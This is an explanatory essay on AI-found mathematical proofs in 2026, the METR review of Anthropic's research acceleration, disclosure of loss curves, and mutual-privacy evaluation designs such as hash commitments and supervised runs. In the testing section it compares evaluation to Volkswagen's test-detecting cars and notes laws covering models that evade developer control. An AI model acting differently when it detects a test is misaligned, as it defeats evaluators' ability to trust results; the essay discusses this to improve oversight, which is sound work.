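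Anthropic had its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October and published it ten days later, on the same day as OpenAI. Its paper already mentions OpenAI's result. At least one company had probably heard what the other was about to announce and didn't want to come second. It may have learned this from reporters, since both companies spoke to the journal *Science*, but a planned joint release would look much the same.

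News about a release is different from news that starts the search, which is what happened with Navier–Stokes. A rumour that started a search would have been much more useful for 3-SAT than for VP ≠ VNP. Most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and proving it would also have proved P ≠ NP, so the problem was unattractive. Anyone who heard that the hypothesis was false would have known to look for an algorithm. Most experts also believed VP ≠ VNP, so a company that heard a rumour of a proof would have learned only that one was within reach.

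Even then, a company would have had to find the proof. Unless one company obtained the other's method, the two cases are good evidence that more than one company's models can do mathematics at this level. They don't show that the models are equally good, because the companies may have needed very different numbers of attempts.

The time a company could have gained by secrecy is harder to estimate. If OpenAI found its 3-SAT algorithm after 16 October, Anthropic was at most ten days ahead, whereas GCHQ was years ahead in cryptography. If OpenAI found it earlier, its lead could have been longer. Outsiders also learn of duplicate discoveries only when both companies publish, and a company that comes second gets little credit for publishing. There may be more duplicates that nobody has announced, and private results that no competitor is close to finding.

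Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- The companies' logs would show when each first gave a problem to its model. If OpenAI started on 3-SAT before 16 October, news of Anthropic's discovery can't have been the reason.
- The prompts would show whether somebody told a model which answer to look for.
- A comparison of the proofs could reveal a leak of ideas. Both 3-SAT methods count the solutions as well as finding whether there are any, but this could follow naturally from the kind of algebra used. Unusual choices that serve no purpose, such as the same odd constants, would be more suspicious.

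Outsiders can already compare the proofs. Some overlap would be innocent, since both models could learn from the same literature. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that connects the difficulty of certain search problems with the algebra behind fast matrix multiplication. The companies hold the logs and prompts, and would have to release them or let someone independent inspect them before they could be compared too.

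### Seventeen million lines and five pages

Anthropic's other two big proofs are extremes of length. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers L-functions as well as the zeta function. Aaronson puts the Lean code at 17.4 million lines, which would fill about 348,000 pages at 50 lines a page.

Lean can check the whole proof, but mathematicians can't learn number theory from it. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. He was confident that the proof was correct, partly because nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed.

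This theorem may also have been proved twice. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Snyder linked to an announcement about Alessandro Masullo and suggested that a human might have proved the hypothesis several months earlier, in 2% as many pages. If that proof is correct, it would affect who gets priority and give mathematicians a much shorter proof to study.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator here is a rule that sends each vector in a space to a vector in the same space and respects addition and scaling. The problem is whether every operator has some smaller part of the space, containing more than the zero vector, that it never sends a vector out of.

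Every operator on a finite-dimensional space with complex numbers maps some line through the origin into itself. Turning the plane by 90 degrees moves every real line through the origin, but it sends (1, i) to (−i, 1), which is −i times (1, i), so the complex line made up of the multiples of (1, i) maps to itself. In an infinite-dimensional space, an operator may have no such line. The operator that turns the sequence (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, c, …) has none, but the sequences that start with 0 form an invariant subspace, because the operator sends each of them to another sequence that starts with 0.

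Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the standard kind of infinite space, has a closed invariant subspace. An operator is bounded if it stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor. Claude constructed a bounded operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Per Enflo's 1987 counterexample, for a different kind of infinite space, took about 100 pages.

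A specialist can read the five-page invariant subspace proof and judge how new its idea is, but nobody can yet do this for the Riemann proof. Alpöge announced the Riemann result himself, so readers with questions know which person to ask. The invariant subspace paper lists Claude as its author, and the 3-SAT paper lists Anthropic.

### What the companies disclosed

For these later proofs, both companies published less about their searches than about the theorems:

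| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal | Internal |
| Date found | 18 October for local smoothing | 16 October for 3-SAT |
| Prompts | None reported | Not in the 3-SAT paper's account of how Claude found the algorithm |
| Number of attempts | None reported | Not in that account either |
| Computing or cost | None reported | 14 million output tokens for the core 3-SAT algorithm |

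The search that Anthropic described produced 14 million tokens, while OpenAI's agents produced more than 9,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes. At $50 per million tokens, the public price of GPT-6 Astra that Willison used for his Navier–Stokes estimate, Anthropic's search would cost $700. The internal Claude model may cost more to run, and this estimate covers only the search's output. If Anthropic had also tried 100 other problems at the same cost without success, it would have spent about $71,000 in total to get this one algorithm.

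## What outsiders could measure

The companies published little about how they found their later proofs, so outsiders have had to judge the models' progress in other ways. Anyone can count the famous problems that have been solved. An evaluator can also negotiate with a company to see its internal data.

### Counting famous problems

At the start of December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) looked at the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics and found that 32 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

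The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, which is sensible because no company can pick the problems that suit its model. djbinder also used it to test the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues had found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, though the two figures are not independent if both include the same proofs.

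Mentions measure how much mathematicians write about a problem, which is only loosely related to how hard it is. Hundreds of papers mention the Exponential Time Hypothesis because they assume it. One proof can also count more than once. The theorem on local smoothing also settled the Kakeya conjecture, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the list includes both problems in either pair, the 32 solutions come from fewer than 32 discoveries.

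Comparing decades is also tricky because names change. Number theorists now call the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture the modularity theorem, so a search for the old name could miss many papers.

The number would change with a different ranking. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having AI models judge which of two is more important, and ProofAtlas warns that the result is not an expert consensus. The list's October edition marks 243 of the 500 problems as having solved subcases, so anyone counting solutions has to decide how to treat partial ones. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, for example, is partial because it leaves out the mass gap.

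### How withheld results distort the count

A count of newly solved problems depends on when people learn of the solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's site between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

Companies can cause the same delay on purpose. Suppose a model solves four famous problems every month, and its developer publishes nothing until the fourth month:

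| Month | Solved | Published | Total solved | Total published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a model solves research problems at a constant rate, but its results from the first three months are kept private and then published along with those from the fourth. After three months, someone who counts publications will think that the model can't solve any of these problems. In the fourth month she will see a burst at four times the real rate, and in the fifth an apparent slump.

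OpenAI kept its October results private for at most 39 days, which matters little in a six-month count but would badly distort a monthly chart. djbinder's count leaves out proofs that companies still keep private, so the true number of solved problems on the list is at least 32, unless some of the published proofs are wrong.

Even a complete count of solved problems would be a poor measure of a model's ability. The count rises when a company tries more problems or spends more on computing, and djbinder's count also includes solutions by people who had heavy AI assistance. Epoch AI calls results like the unit distance disproof an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research. Thirty-two successes are much stronger evidence of that than one, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

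### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, had access to far more than published results. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is improving its models than before, and how much of the change is due to AI doing the research.

METR's visit to Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own description, which lists internal data on each stage of training, the computing used, internal models'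 benchmark scores and forecasts for a future model.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR settled on "about twice" and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

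The internal models made some difference. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document gave an estimate of about 1.7. He also notes that the results from released models alone could fit a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate, which he thinks the internal models rule out. But the change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a blogger's page of comments that began in 2024 and is still growing, suggests another explanation. OpenAI's progress on the index doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI systems doing research. Public scores show that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later,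 which may be the same gain arriving late.

METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025 and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR's internal evidence might show which explanation is better, but readers can't see most of it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them.

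That is a reasonable arrangement for information about training methods, which competitors could copy. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

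The terms were still better than those of an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. For that assessment, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, and had to let the company review and edit its text.

The most revealing part of the later visit was a comparison between the public and private versions of one document, which ordinary readers could not have made. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was also just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent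 with that number, but few readers would have guessed how close the factor was to 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator with this kind of access to OpenAI's logs could tell mathematicians whether "a single prompt to a single agent" meant one attempt at each problem or the best of several, without revealing how the company trains its models.

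### OpenAI publishes its loss record

On 22 November OpenAI published figures that AI companies normally keep to themselves. They concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is

$$-\ln p$$

and its pretraining loss is the average over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is e raised to that power, would be 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

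OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

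In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw thinks METR overlooked a simple explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the jump is partly an effect of timing, like the burst in month 4 of the table. AI may still have helped, but the curve alone can't show how much.

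Loss also misses much of what makes a model good at mathematics. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. METR has since suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, which would explain why the loss curve bends sharply in 2026 but two broader capability indexes don't. This is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

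OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He wants companies to agree on limits to loss and to cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough.

This put some pressure on Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suspected that the redacted parts of METR's report contained Anthropic's equivalent figures. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was "responding in kind". If Calvin is right, Anthropic considered the numbers too sensitive to publish in early November, then released at least some of them a month later, after a competitor had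 published first.

Voluntary disclosure has limits. OpenAI chose the test text, which is small and private, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data.

### Tests that protect both sides' secrets

A company doesn't want an evaluator to take away its model, and an evaluator doesn't want the company to take away the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Write P for what each side wants to hide and R for what it needs from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem arises when

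$$P_M\cap R_E\neq\emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad P_E\cap R_M\neq\emptyset$$

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. In mathematics, the evaluator may need to know which model is running and what it trained on, while the company may want to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure that she stays within the agreed rules. Watching her could reveal her problems.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators are usually at a disadvantage to the company whose AI they test. Evaluators send their questions to the company's computers and have to trust its promise not to keep a copy. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, which knew the official emissions test well enough to program its cars to recognize it and behave differently. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because a company that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part.

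One remedy is a neutral intermediary that both sides allow to see everything. Another is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that can hide data even from the machine's owner. An early demonstration could only run benchmarks and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, so it is far from handling 10,000 agents working on a theorem. An intermediary is more realistic for now, if the companies will accept one.

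Mathematicians could give an intermediary unpublished lemmas like those in First Proof, and a company could have an internal model try them, even one it would never release to the public. The intermediary would report how many the model solved and its version number. The version number could be arbitrary and reveal nothing about the model's design, but it would let people check later whether the company had released the same model, which was hard to do with o3.

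**Supervised runs.** An evaluator could watch the internal model work on the company's own machines, record every attempt and end the test at an agreed time. This would give her a success rate without the company having to hand over its model. She would need many problems to get a precise estimate. If the model solved 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 36% to 81%. If it solved 60 out of 100, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%.

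**Dated commitments.** The digital fingerprint that a company could use to date an unpublished proof is called a cryptographic hash. With the common method SHA-256, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. No practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint, or to make a different file with the same one, is publicly known. The procedure has three steps:

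1. The company adds a long random number to the file with its proof. Without it, an outsider could guess a very short text, such as "the conjecture is false", and check the guess against the fingerprint.
2. It posts the fingerprint on a site that it doesn't control and that records the date.
3. When it publishes the proof and the random number, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare.

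With such dates, djbinder could have counted each solution in the month a company found it, or at least by the month the company committed to it. But a company could post fingerprints of a thousand shaky drafts and later open only the few correct ones. To avoid suspicion of this, it could first post a fingerprint of its complete list of problems, then promise to open the list on a fixed day. Competitors would learn nothing before that day, and afterwards everyone could see which problems the company had failed to solve.

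A fingerprint shouldn't earn priority, though, because other mathematicians can't use it.

Secrecy also makes tests harder to check, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators. In mathematics, an easier solution is to publish the problems and the graders' reports after the run, since a problem the model has already seen isn't much use for the next test.

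Companies could fairly object that they know best how to get good work out of their own models. Anthropic once said it could have helped ARC (now METR) if it had known more about ARC's methods. To address this, a company could hand over its preferred prompts and settings before anyone opens the problems.

### What the rules require

No current rule would have made OpenAI name the 100 problems it said it had solved in September.

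California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring AI companies to disclose private mathematical results, because it covers models they use only internally. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from such use and regularly send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. This definition doesn't cover a theorem about prime numbers. A practical way to factor 2048-bit numbers might come up in an assessment of cyberattacks, but mathematicians wouldn't see it because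 the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on the most serious risks of their most powerful models by the time they put them on the market. The Act does not apply to research and testing before then. Once a model is on the market, the company must publish a summary of its training data, using an official template that includes whether it trained on users' interactions with the model. This would help somewhat with Buckmaster's question about his drafts, but only if OpenAI sold the model in Europe, and the summary would not identify whose data was used.

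A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). If a company never releases a model, that access period never begins. The government won't disclose details of how the framework operates, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Even if officials learned of an unpublished proof through the framework, they would have no evident duty to tell mathematicians.
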